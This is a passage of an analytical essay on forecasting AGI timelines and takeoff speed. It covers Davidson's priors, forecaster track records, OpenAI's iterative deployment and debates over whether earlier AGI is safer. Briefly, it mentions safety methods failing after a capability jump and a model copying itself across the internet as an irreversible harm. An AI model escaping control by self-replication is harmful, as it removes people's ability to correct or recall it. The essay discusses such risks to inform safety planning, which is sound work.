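Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced the same problem when estimating the chance that someone will develop AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20%, but it assumes that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, 1956. Davidson instead assumed a first-year chance of 1 in N. After n years without success, the chance for the following year is then 1 in (N + n).

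He looked at four reference classes to choose N. Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build suggested from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000. Inventions that transformed work and society suggested less than 1 in 130, and famous mathematical conjectures about 1 in 170. Technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 suggested less than 1 in 100, because a higher probability would imply implausibly many breakthroughs each decade.

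| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |

The highest answer is more than 20 times the lowest. Davidson preferred 1 in 300. After allowing for growth in research, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He called the choice of classes highly subjective.

He meant the 8% as a starting point, before looking at how good AI had become. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models largely drafted this RAND report under human direction. Moving from 8% to 50% means treating the evidence since 2020 as about 11 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. With evidence that strong,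 the choice between a 4% prior and an 8% prior matters much less.

### When humans no longer do all the research

All these rates come from a world in which people did the research. If the chance of a jump depends on how much progress is made rather than how many years pass, faster research brings jumps sooner. A 1% chance per decade becomes 2% at twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, and almost 10% at ten times the old pace.

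The forecast from Davidson's model also depends on what the model counts. With his preferred starting chance, counting calendar years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting the work of AI researchers gave 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%. The last two figures were higher because research work and computing power were both growing fast.

The conjectures show how badly an old rate can fail. If each open problem has a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year, we should expect one from a list of 20 to be settled about every eight or nine years. AI has helped settle at least two famous problems since September. People can pick such examples afterwards from a long list, but these two are still a reason for caution about rates that depended on human effort.

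Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and increasingly to drive their own development. He has seen results that outsiders haven't. But he is comparing these jumps with the progress of the past three years, so they might all lie on a steep trend. The objection is a good reason to raise the rate, but we can't tell from it how far.

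### Base rates against causal models

Critics of base rates prefer to model how AI research works and see whether the model produces a jump. Gradualists reply that such models are easy to adjust to support a conclusion the forecaster already favours. For example, if a forecast multiplies five uncertain inputs, few readers would object to making each one 30% larger, but together those changes make the result 3.7 times as large. That is nearly as large as Sempere's adjustment in odds.

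Training in the use of base rates seems to help forecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in four years of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The training taught people to look for comparable cases, but it also taught other habits, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to base rates.

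Specialist knowledge helps on some questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

The most relevant test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) made predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled so far. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. They had given Olympiad gold by 2025 probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively.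 But both groups overestimated progress in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, expecting them to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they did.

Yet across all the questions, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the group's median forecast didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. "No change" and "the trend continues" are very different predictions for AI. When test scores have been rising quickly, predicting no change means predicting that progress will suddenly stop.

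Detailed models of AI have a thinner record. Sarma and colleagues report that an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI could not distinguish expert predictions from non-expert ones, or from predictions that had already failed. They also note that few outsiders have tested the most influential models. After publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, then moved back to expecting superintelligence next year. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but shifts this large suggest that a detailed model can't yet settle the date.

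A forecaster can use both methods. Suppose the base rate gives a 1% chance of a jump in the next decade, a causal model gives 40%, and the forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that the model is right. The combined forecast is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%

Halving the base rate would lower this estimate by less than half a percentage point, while halving the trust in the model would lower it to about 5%. To get back near 1%, the forecaster would need to be almost certain that the model is wrong, and the record of past technologies can't justify that certainty about a machine that does research.

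### Should companies release models to learn from them?

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why it now expects continuous progress and how that changes its approach to safety. If a jump is coming, all anyone can do is practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, for this reason. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so the company releases each model and watches what happens, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

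Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the new position inclined the company to release models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the related complaint that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions, and argues that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

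A case from this summer partly supports both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff with limited access to a model designed for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. That conclusion is fair, but the model was only in restricted use inside the company, so the experience supports cautious trials more than public release.

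Iterative deployment also works only if people survive each mistake and can correct it. If each release carried a 1% risk of irreversible disaster, the combined risk over 20 releases would be about 18%. Continuity helps only if what developers learn from each release reduces the risk of the next by more than the models' growing power increases it.

### Is sooner safer?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon but takes a long time to become superintelligence. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) set out the case for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully accepts it.

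They agree that a late, slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that delay makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI, all Western and most worried about the risks, so they might have found it easier to agree to slow down than a larger and more varied group would later. Delay could also create an overhang, a stock of chips much larger than the best current systems use. If developers then found a better method, they could run it on all those chips at once and progress would jump.

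The argument also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it. During takeoff, researchers can test safety methods on powerful systems, and governments can respond to dangers they can see. If a month during takeoff is worth three months beforehand, bringing AGI forward by a year is worthwhile only if it lengthens takeoff by more than four months. One commenter guessed that a month of safety research during takeoff is worth ten months beforehand. Another estimated that a pause gains about six months now and loses three later. On that estimate, a pause does harm if the later months are worth more than twice as much as the earlier ones.

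A third commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and safety is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, the chance is 25% with speeding up and 3% without it, so speeding up is better unless one is about 98% sure of the first world. But this result depends almost entirely on the guess that speeding up raises survival tenfold in the second world, which is the point in dispute.

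OpenAI's conduct has weakened the case. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman was trying to expand the world's chip supply, although he had argued for moving quickly because a larger supply later would be dangerous. Chinese companies have also joined the race, so the companies that would have to coordinate are no longer all Western. The plan also relies on companies slowing down once the danger is clear. Pachocki now thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also sees people's need for powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI as a strong reason to continue.

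### Waiting for warning signs

Hanson, by contrast, sees gradual progress as a reason to wait before working on AI risk. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) argues that society already uses law, competition and social norms to control firms and governments that are smarter and more powerful than any individual. Unless one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, these methods should work on AI too, and people will know much more about the problems once they appear. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he added that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and that money spent now can't be spent later.

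*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies that the signs may already be strong enough to justify work, and that Christiano considers the work urgent although he doubts there will be a sudden explosion. Hanson's argument was stronger in 2017, when he could describe advanced AI as possibly centuries away. Many of the signs have now arrived, so a gradualist who took his argument seriously then should now want a good deal of work on safety.

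Waiting is most dangerous if there is a jump. In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao lists the reasons a jump would matter and gives most weight to the risk that safety methods that worked before it may stop working afterwards. Their earlier success could also make people feel safer than they are, and the first clear warning might come too late to act on.

Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which signs would change the plan. Their examples are AI that can complete, by itself, software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would force planners to revise any assumption that AGI is far away. The best models can already finish some tasks that take a person about a week, so the first sign may be close.

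### When a small chance is enough

A planner doesn't always need a precise forecast. Preparing for a jump is worthwhile if

chance of a jump × harm that preparation would prevent > cost of preparing

Suppose preparation would prevent 500 units of harm if a jump came. If it costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile when the chance of a jump is above 0.2%, so someone who starts from the base rate of 1% per decade and someone who accepts Sempere's 5.5% should both prepare. If it costs 20 units, the chance must be above 4%, so only the one who accepts Sempere's estimate should.

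The harm is so large in this comparison because some errors can't be undone. Nobody can recall a model that has copied itself across the internet, whereas a company that delays a safe model by three months can release it later.

Sarma and colleagues warn that the same reasoning can justify almost any expense if one imagines a large enough disaster. Precautions can also cause harms that are easy to overlook. They can create rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, or discourage people from building defensive tools. A badly designed precaution could even make a disaster more likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that would be useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who can test AI systems and forums in which countries can coordinate.

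The continuity prior matters more for drastic measures than for modest ones. A government considering a ten-year ban on training larger models needs to know whether the chance of a jump is 1% or 10%, but a government deciding whether to hire 50 people who understand the models does not.
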